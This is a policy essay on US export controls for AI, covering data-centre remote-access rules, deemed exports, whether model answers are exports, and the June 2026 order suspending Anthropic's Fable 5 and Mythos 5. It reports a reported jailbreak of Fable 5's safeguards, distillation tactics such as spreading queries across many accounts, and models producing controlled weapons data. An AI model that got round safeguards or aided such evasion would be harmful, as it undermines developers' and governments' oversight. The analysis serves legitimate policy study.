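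The UAE arrangement also uses a named list to permit sales instead of forbidding them. CustomsMobile's copy of the list covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations. A company can ask BIS to be added. A front company gains nothing by changing its name, because the new name isn't approved. However, every honest newcomer has to wait for BIS to examine it.

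### Nationality inside a laboratory

A nationality test is hardest to apply inside a laboratory, because colleagues exchange technical information all day. Under the deemed export rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague can require a licence. The requirement depends on the colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a French citizen counts as French. American permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status do not count as foreign persons. The test is therefore based on legal status, which is a rough guide to whether a government can put pressure on someone.

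An employer normally starts by classifying the technology the new employee will see. If sending it to the employee's country would require a licence, the employer applies to BIS before giving access. The application describes the technology, the job, and the person's education, work history and immigration status. The employer usually adds a plan for keeping the person away from other controlled technology, using measures such as locked rooms and restricted accounts. BIS consults other departments, as it does for shipments, and often attaches conditions. Employers who sponsor certain work visas must also state on the petition whether the job needs such a licence.

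Using a controlled machine does not usually reveal controlled technology. A Chinese doctoral student in California can generally run a program on an H100 without a deemed export licence, because the chip stays where it is and the student does not learn how to make one.

This system works well enough in a factory, where an employer can lock up the drawings for one process, but AI researchers often share code, experimental results and internal discussions across a whole team. If the shared code were controlled and 60 of a laboratory's 300 researchers were Chinese citizens without permanent residence, the laboratory would need up to 60 licences. Until it had them, it would have to divide the team's files and meetings by nationality.

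Many people could be affected. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned theirs in the United States. The share who would need licences is smaller, because some have become American citizens or permanent residents.

Federal law restricts citizenship discrimination, so employers cannot comply with export controls simply by hiring only Americans. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export compliance checks had discriminated against some non-citizens. Companies must collect the information needed for export control without using it to screen out lawful workers.

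BIS has mostly avoided applying nationality tests to AI research. Its October 2023 chip rule did not extend the new regional stability licence requirements to deemed exports. Its short-lived control on model weights had an exception for many permanent employees. The June 2026 order against Anthropic went much further by covering every foreign national.

### When the danger does not depend on the holder

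All four tests are based on the assumption that the same item is more dangerous in some hands than others. This assumption is sound for rivalry between states. Chips that help China's armed forces design weapons threaten American interests in a way that the same chips in British hands do not. Officials can also judge a government by its past conduct and alliances, whereas an exporter has no reliable way to learn a private buyer's intentions.

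The assumption is weaker for misuse by individuals and small groups. BIS justified the AI Diffusion Rule partly by citing a Department of Homeland Security finding that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop for "both state and non-state actors". A person who wants to make such a weapon may live in Ohio or Frankfurt and work for a company whose owner raises no concern. The destination test lets that company buy the chips, and licensing officials may never examine what its employee does with them.

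The harm from an accident depends little on who holds the model. If a model disables a hospital's computers because its developer trained it badly, the damage is the same whether the developer's parent company is in Seattle or Shenzhen. A destination rule can reduce this risk only indirectly, by limiting how many organisations can train such a model or by attaching conditions to the chips they buy.

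A government could base another country's export status partly on that country's AI safety laws. BIS was willing to double a country's quota in return for national security assurances, and it could similarly ask for independent testing of powerful models. But this would put no pressure on countries that already receive chips freely, and it would not apply to developers in the United States.

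## Deciding whether remote use counts as an export

A licence requirement based on delivery, ownership or nationality works only if someone receives the controlled item. A Chinese company can rent 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a Norwegian data centre, train a model on them over the internet and download the finished weights, while the chips stay in Norway and belong to someone else. A person in Beijing can also send questions to a model running in Oregon and receive only the answers. A drafter who wants to control either kind of use has to decide whether the law should treat it as an export.

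### Computing capacity as a service

The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology, and for years BIS did not count rented computing power as any of these. In January 2009, it answered a company's question on the subject in a written advisory opinion. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network falls outside the EAR. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

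In January 2011 BIS said that a cloud company does not need deemed export licences for its foreign network administrators, even if they can see controlled drawings that a customer has stored on its servers. BIS reasoned that the company is not the exporter of its customers' data.

BIS reaffirmed its general position in 2014. According to Legal 500, BIS took the same view of hosted software. Letting a foreign user run a program on an American server was not an export if the user could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

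None of these opinions concerned AI chips, which had no list entry of their own until October 2022. Once BIS stopped Chinese companies from buying the chips, renting them abroad became the obvious substitute. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips. It attributes this to data centres that served Chinese customers and, probably, to smuggling. Import totals cannot show how much each contributed.

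The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says the House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American hosted software. BIS had argued for the bill, but it was still not law on 18 November, when WilmerHale described BIS's decision to act without it. If Congress does not enact it before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

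### The new control on data centres

The rule that BIS published on 19 November 2026 restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent them to certain customers, but it does not declare that the rental itself is an export. As National Law Review describes it, the new section 744.24 requires a licence for some exports, re-exports and transfers of advanced chips, or servers containing them. The exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that supplies, or is about to supply, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power "to or for" restricted companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Group D:5 country such as China. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the ratings of all the chips concerned.

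The requirement applies to data centres in any foreign country. No licence exception is available, and BIS reviews applications case by case. American-owned data centres abroad are covered too, although they have an exemption under the separate requirement for five countries.

National Law Review points out that section 744.24 does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule, but if it rented 1,000 in Frankfurt, the data centre's supplier would need a licence. American authorities can, however, more easily inspect the Virginia data centre and order its owner to cut the customer off.

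BIS counts "linked data centers" together if a network lets them share resources and workloads as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its chips among several buildings. The link can be physical or digital.

If a data centre crosses the threshold only after its chips have arrived, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs authorisation even if it had no part in importing the chips. According to Katten, a supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in writing.

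### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore give restricted companies access to at most 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule's annual allowance for a single buyer was more than twice as large, but it limited shipments, while the new threshold limits access to chips that may have arrived years earlier.

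The time such a cluster needs for a training run depends on its utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. At 40% utilisation and the H100's 16-bit speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second:

757 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (3.0 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 10.6 years

At 50% utilisation the run would take about eight and a half years. Training with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, could halve either figure. So a cluster of this size is far too small for a frontier training run, but large enough to train several smaller models discussed above.

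| Training run | Operations | Time on 757 H100s at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| ESM3, a protein-design model | About 10²⁴ | About 39 days |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 4 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | About 4 years |
| The AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for weights | 10²⁶ | About 10.6 years |

Chips also count the same toward the threshold whether the customer uses them for training or inference. If one copy of a very large model needs about three dozen chips, 757 H100s could run about 20 copies, each serving many users at once.

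The law firms describe how chips are counted differently. WilmerHale refers to the access restricted companies receive at a data centre, which suggests a combined total, while Katten refers to access provided to a single company. If BIS combines customers, 20 Chinese start-ups that each rent 50 H100s from one data centre would together exceed the threshold. On either reading, one Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres without exceeding the threshold at any of them. Using all 7,000 chips to train one model, it could complete 10²⁶ operations in a little over a year. But training a single model efficiently would require connecting the sites, which could make them linked data centres.

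### Knowing the customer's customers

A chip supplier does not normally know who rents a data centre's computers. In Note 3 to the new control, BIS therefore expects the supplier to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. These checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

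Without this presumption, a supplier would be safer not asking a data centre operator who its customers are. The presumption does little against an operator that lies convincingly or a customer that rents through a shell company. It can also block harmless sales, because an operator with no Chinese customers may have promised to keep its customers' identities confidential.

The words "to or for" extend the control to indirect customers. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble applies the control to a customer outside the restricted countries that trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. Suppose a French developer rents 2,000 H100s in Sweden and supplies its model to a Chinese bank. The data centre's chip supplier may then need a licence, even though the bank has no access to the chips. The wording does not make clear whether all 2,000 chips count or only those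 the developer uses to serve the bank.

Computing power for commercial recommender systems is exempt if the customer uses it for nothing else and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. Katten found that the preamble conflicts with the exemption by giving operators that serve recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence. The regulation's text should prevail, but Katten advises companies to confirm the exemption before relying on it. The exemption is also hard to enforce, because the same chips can switch from ranking products to training a language model, and a data centre may not be able to tell which they are doing.

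Data centres that already supplied "significant" computing power to restricted companies must have a licence, not just a pending application, by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS did not define "significant volume", but the term probably refers to the 12 million threshold.

### Whether BIS has the authority

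According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls. Without it, a Chinese company barred from buying large numbers of advanced chips could rent them and train the same models. BIS warns that such computing power could help in developing weapons of mass destruction faster, support cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset military balances.

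These are reasons for BIS to have the power, but a statute must still grant it. BIS has a strong case that existing law does so for new shipments, because ECRA lets it control chip exports and it has long required licences based on what a recipient will do with an item. Its case is also reasonable when a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has, because ECRA's definition of an in-country transfer includes a change in an item's end use.

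WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule. It argues that BIS appears to be regulating a service that foreign companies provide outside the United States, even though BIS had advised for years that the service was not subject to the EAR. BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that the agency thought it needed a new law. That is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, since an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has. WilmerHale also sees signs of disagreement within the government, because BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

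The legal basis is weakest for existing arrangements. A data centre that has rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company since 2024 might keep doing so after the rule takes effect, with no chip crossing a border and no change in use or user. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would exempt the operator from. BIS could still pressure the operator by refusing licences for its next chips.

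BIS says the older requirement, section 744.23, always covered some remote use. Since 2023, that section has applied to advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. BIS reads those words to include chips in a data centre where such an entity is the only remote user or uses more than half of the computing power. Section 744.23 has no 12 million TPP threshold. It would cover the chips in a data centre that has 100 H100s and rents 60 to a Chinese company, but only section 744.24 would cover those in a data centre that has 10,000 and rents 1,000 to such a company.

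The words "for an entity" can naturally include chips that a broker buys on a Chinese company's behalf. They fit a tenant less well, and the 2023 regulation mentioned neither remote users nor a 50% share. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the earlier law as having a gap that allowed remote access, and Legal 500 also says American export controls did not previously bar it. If BIS tried to penalise a supplier for a 2024 sale, the supplier could argue that the agency's own opinions had given it no fair warning.

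### Whether an answer from a model is an export

Section 744.24 does not cover most queries to American models, because those models usually run on chips in the United States. A control on these queries would have to treat either access to the model as an export of the model or the answers themselves as exports. The Commerce Department relied on the first idea in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models.

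Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the existing regulations do not support treating remote use of a model as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily one, because neither has to reveal the technology. A person who queries a model receives a reply but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Letting a foreign engineer at the company work directly with the weights, however, probably is a release.

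The treatment of ordinary software supports this argument. The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. An American company can give a foreign employee in California the object code of a controlled program without a deemed export licence, even though a skilled engineer could slowly reconstruct some of the source code from it. Someone who only queries a model receives less than that employee does. The comparison helps users abroad less, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. Their best argument is the one in the cloud opinions, that only the answer has left the United States.

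### The reply from distillation

The government would likely reply that enough answers can amount to a transfer of the model's abilities. Through distillation, a developer can train its own model on a strong model's answers without obtaining the strong model's weights. Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities through systematic queries.

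DeepSeek's published results on its own models show how much capability distillation can transfer. In January 2025 it trained smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead trained the same base model through large-scale reinforcement learning. An outsider who queried a closed model would probably gain less from each answer, because many developers hide their models' full reasoning, while DeepSeek could train on all of R1's.

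These results show that distillation is a serious way around a control on weights, but they do not make each answer a release. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which also takes a lot of work and which BIS does not treat as a release. Nearly all users ask too few questions to copy a model. A rule aimed at distillation could instead require a licence for bulk access, although a determined developer would spread its queries over many accounts. With 1,000 accounts, it could collect 800,000 answers in 30 days by asking about 27 questions a day from each, which looks much like ordinary use.

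### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggests a different legal theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, among other activities. A model's explanation of how to make a controlled machine tool may be technology even though the model is not on any control list. This theory avoids the dispute about release because the user clearly receives the answer.

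Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* takes the same view more firmly, arguing that information is equally controlled whether an engineer writes it, someone copies it from a blueprint or a model generates it. It also applies this argument to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's separate rules for weapons and related technical data.

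The Law Reform Institute tested whether AI models would produce controlled technical data, working with an expert who had previously classified weapons technology for the State Department. It asked models from four American developers direct questions about several categories of weapons and did not try to get round their safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled technical data. The Institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, and it withheld the categories to avoid helping people evade the rules. The test shows that models can produce such information, but not how often they do so or how useful it would be to a weapons programme.

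Published information is exempt from export controls, and much of what a model writes repeats its public training data. Just Security objects that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no source contains, and that answering one user is not publication. This objection is persuasive when the model works out something new, but less so when it only gathers facts that anyone could look up.

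If an answer is a controlled export, the developer would usually be responsible, according to Just Security, because the developer decides who may use the model and what safeguards it has. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so the developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model into giving the answer.

Compliance would be very difficult. An expert may need hours to classify one piece of technical information, while a model answers in seconds. The need for a licence also depends on the user's nationality and location, and users can lie about both. If a developer blocked every subject that might involve a controlled item, the model would be much less useful to engineers and scientists. Just Security therefore recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for the rest. It also recommends that officials consider whether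 foreign models can give the same answers.

The theory also gives little support to an order that cuts off every foreign user, because it justifies requiring a licence only for particular answers, and most answers do not involve anything on the control list. Rozenshtein accepts that a complete ban could be a precaution if the model's filters failed to stop the dangerous answers, but the government would have to show that they fail. Harvard Law Review adds that the Commerce Department's order named the models rather than any class of answers, and that answers a model has not yet written are at most potential access to technology.

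Sanctions law offers another possible basis for controlling remote use. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, and the statute that authorizes them applies to many dealings besides exports. But the statute forbids controls on "informational materials", a term that may include a model's answers.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle only part of the problem. As Rozenshtein describes it, the bill covers remote access to controlled American technology. AI chips are on the control list, so the bill would let BIS regulate the rental of those chips immediately. But the list has had no entry written for frontier models since ECCN 4E091 was deleted, so BIS would have to add one or find another way to control remote access to them.

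## Controlling what the list missed

A control list covers only what its drafters foresaw. A company may design a product to fall just below a threshold on the list, as Nvidia did with the H20. Or it may build something the list has no entry for, such as a frontier model, now that BIS has deleted ECCN 4E091. An ordinary item can also become dangerous because of who buys it. Governments handle these cases with end-use controls and orders to individual companies.

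### Why lists need a backstop

The missile regime's presumption of denial applies to both listed and unlisted missiles, and European Union law covers unlisted items more generally. Under Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821, an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if the authorities have told it that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. An exporter that knows of such a purpose must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require authorisation.

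American law also uses both the exporter's knowledge and the government's notice, because each side may know things the other doesn't. An exporter usually knows its customers better than officials do. But an intelligence agency may learn something the exporter has no way of discovering, such as that a trading company in Dubai buys parts for a missile factory. A published rule would alert the buyer, so BIS can instead send the exporter an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and reveals little about how BIS found out.

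BIS still pairs the two methods in new rules. Section 744.24, the data-centre control of November 2026, applies to exporters that know of a restricted use. The section also lets BIS inform a company that specified items present an unacceptable risk of diversion to a restricted data centre, as National Law Review notes.

### Letters about chips

On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both speed and connection bandwidth. Six weeks later, the October 2022 rule applied similar thresholds to every exporter.

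In November 2024 BIS reportedly ordered TSMC to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, after investigators found a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei processor. About two months later came the rule requiring chip factories to presume that certain products are controlled. BIS has also used letters in trade disputes. In May 2025 it required the main suppliers of chip-design software to get licences for sales to China, then withdrew the requirement in July after the two governments reached a trade deal.

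These letters were narrower than a published rule. They concerned specific products going to particular countries or, as Just Security describes, to particular trading partners that might be involved in weapons programmes. The suppliers already dealt with the buyers, so they could stop some sales and continue others. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a rival can go on selling a similar product until it gets its own letter or BIS publishes a rule.

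### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, particularly in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required an "individually-validated license" before any export or transfer of either model, according to Bloomberg's account of the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered every destination and every foreign person, wherever located, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.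 The National Law Review (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The company disabled both models for everyone that evening, including Americans, who needed no licence, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Customers also had to look for indirect use, since an internal program could pass a foreign employee's request to one of the models without the employee knowing.

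Two weeks later Lutnick relaxed the requirement for Mythos 5. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the new letter let more than 100 American institutions use the model. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's no longer needed a licence. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on both models.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
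|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreign persons; Anthropic disables it for everyone | Same |
| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for named institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees |
| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn | Licence requirement withdrawn |
| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Available to approved organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

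### What Anthropic promised

*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists three commitments Anthropic made in exchange: to look for and address security risks, to help develop standards for future models, and to report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic published four commitments in more detail:

- It would give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards.
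- It would quickly tell the government about significant misuse and significant jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests to Fable 5. The company said the filter blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

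None of these published measures sorts users by nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the Commerce Department's concern about access by foreign nationals. Fable 5 returned to users around the world. Better safeguards make a model less useful to a foreign intelligence service, but they restrain American criminals just as much, and the order did not cover Americans. The government thus used a rule about foreigners to obtain protections against misuse by anyone.

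### Two accounts of the danger

*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a "cyber weapon" work. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused.

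A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) also blamed the company's response. In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, repeated the claim that Anthropic had refused to pull the model back. He said export controls followed within two hours, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

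In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the jailbreak had revealed a few simple, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. According to CEPA (2026), Anthropic also says that officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details and never genuinely asked it to cooperate. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release.

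Both sides accept that someone outside Anthropic bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how much this mattered and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. Anthropic has published more evidence on how much it mattered. It reported that eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

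That evidence has limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a large commercial interest in the outcome. Its statement of 12 June mentioned only the discovery of flaws, and it did not describe the exploit demonstration until 30 June. The experts signed their letter two days after the order, before the company published its comparisons. The government says it made its own assessment, but outsiders cannot compare that assessment with Anthropic's without seeing the results.

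Other reports suggest a different concern. Semafor reported that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source claim that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this with the company. Either concern would fit Lutnick's legal argument about military intelligence better than the jailbreak does, but neither would explain why he also restricted Fable 5.

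### The legal bases

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), the ECRA provision that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. These controls can include informing a person that a licence is required, so the provision plainly allows the department to act by letter.

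It is unclear whether the models qualified under the section, which applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place. According to S&P Global (2026), he said is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be true of letters based on end-use rules, but it does not explain who identified Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as emerging technology, or when. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, so past practice offers little guidance.

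Lutnick also relied on section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence user or use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for that concern, but it calls the worldwide reach of the requirement unprecedented. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not identify the military-intelligence uses that the models would assist.

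The government could reply that diversion usually begins with a recipient who looks harmless. A Chinese agency could open an account through a company in Singapore, and Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so an order limited to China and Russia would have been easy to evade. This is a reasonable argument for covering customers in third countries, but a weak one for covering Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whom the company could identify and supervise. Including them also risked locking out some of the people needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

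Both provisions apply only when a controlled item is exported, and it is doubtful that answering a user's question counts as an export. Mayer Brown adds that Lutnick did not name any item whose development, production or use required the models, which leaves it unclear whether the models count as controlled technology.

BIS is usually reluctant to apply nationality tests to AI research, so covering foreigners inside the United States was also a departure. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says the Biden administration made exemptions from the deemed export rule because it was concerned about the effect on American business.

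### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that the order had cut off Legion's developers in Canada, and that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a temporary block on enforcement.

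ECRA makes such a suit difficult because it exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary provisions for judicial review of federal agencies. A court can still consider a claim that an agency acted wholly outside its powers. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Legion argued that no statute could support the order and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance.

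The court never decided these questions. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. The Commerce Department could therefore send another letter on the same legal theory. If it again withdrew the controls within weeks, a court might again have no chance to rule.

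Congress learned somewhat more. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked about his legal authority and technical evidence, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would persuade him to lift the restriction. It is unclear whether the department replied in writing.

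Kessler answered some of these points at the July hearing. He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for such assessments. CAISI tests frontier models, partly under agreements with their developers. In S&P Global's account of the hearing, Kessler did not state a standard for the next model. Asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies, he replied that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

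### Acting early without a parameter

Lutnick sent the order three days after the models' release and about a day after Amazon's findings reportedly reached the government. Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. If Fable 5 was as dangerous as Sacks claimed, the government acted before any known large harm, when no one could have sued for damages.

Part of that speed came from omitting a technical parameter. Lutnick named two products without saying which of their properties required a licence, so other developers could interpret his decision in several ways. Perhaps the government objected to any model that could produce the results in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's figures, that would include at least eight other models, one of them a Chinese model that an American letter could not withdraw. Or perhaps the government objected only to a model with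 exceptional hacking abilities and imperfect safeguards. That would cover fewer models in June 2026, but if Anthropic is right to doubt that any developer can make safeguards impossible to bypass, it could cover most frontier models once rivals matched those abilities.

Hoefer describes a choice between controlling new risk and controlling capability. Under the first approach, the government restricts a model only if it lets an adversary do substantially more than existing tools allow. Anthropic's defence depended on this test. Under the second, the government can restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models share it. Hoefer sees a serious argument for the second approach, because a government that waits for proof of a new risk may act too late to contain it. The second approach is also easier to administer, since officials need not know what every other model can do.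 But restricting an ability that is already widely available is burdensome and denies an adversary little.

The order influenced other companies even without a standard. On 26 June, after a government request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers. In July Kessler warned that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if developers did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. In October Michael said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line.

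Such warnings may make developers more careful, but they also give officials leverage that isn't necessarily tied to danger. In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

Suspicion of political motives was hard to dispel because the administration was already fighting Anthropic. The company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Courts disagreed about that label. Kelley (2026) reported in August, in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, that a California judge had found it to be unlawful retaliation. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security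 Risk Suit Against DOD* describes a later appeals court decision for the Pentagon. This history does not prove that the June order was retaliation, but a standard written in advance would have let outsiders check whether the government was treating Anthropic like any other developer.

Officials need some discretion because there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model's hacking ability is, and a new threat may not match any measure written beforehand. But the August 2022 letter to Nvidia shows that an urgent, private order can include a rough threshold. The government could have told Anthropic which test results would require a licence and which would end the requirement, then published as much of that standard as secrecy allowed.

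### A temporary place on the list

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items the list does not yet cover. The Y stands for the item type, so software goes into 0D521 and technology into 0E521. An entry normally lasts one year while the government decides whether to create a permanent one, but BIS can extend it. BIS used this category in January 2020 for the geospatial imagery software described earlier.

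BIS can publish such an entry without waiting for public comments. The entry would bind every developer whose model met the description, and each developer could check its model against the text. The expiry date would also force officials to reconsider the entry. In 2020 BIS required no licence for exports of the imagery software to Canada. If it had taken the same approach to Fable 5, and Anthropic had been able to separate its users by country, Legion's developers could have kept their access.

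Even with the category, BIS would have to choose the missing parameter, and training compute is a poor guide to hacking ability. An entry for models would also do little to control remote use if supplying a model's answer is not an export. Its main advantage over a letter is that BIS would have to state publicly what it was trying to control.

### Proposals for a standard evaluation

Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its current proposal has four criteria:

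- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack;
- how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

On such a scale, a technique that unlocks one minor ability would score low, while one that reliably unlocks many serious attacks and is already circulating online would score high. A government could attach a response to each level, giving developers the published link between findings and restrictions that Hoefer says is missing. However, the first criterion builds in the new-risk approach that Anthropic relied on in June. Companies that the scale would govern are writing it, so a regulator would need to set the levels and check the scores independently.

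Rasser, of the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, proposes a review agency created by statute. It would normally examine a frontier model for 30 days before release. If someone reported an acute threat after release, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim before issuing a temporary order. Independent evaluators would test the finding, and the agency would have to publish a written decision within 30 days. An order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and courts could review the result.
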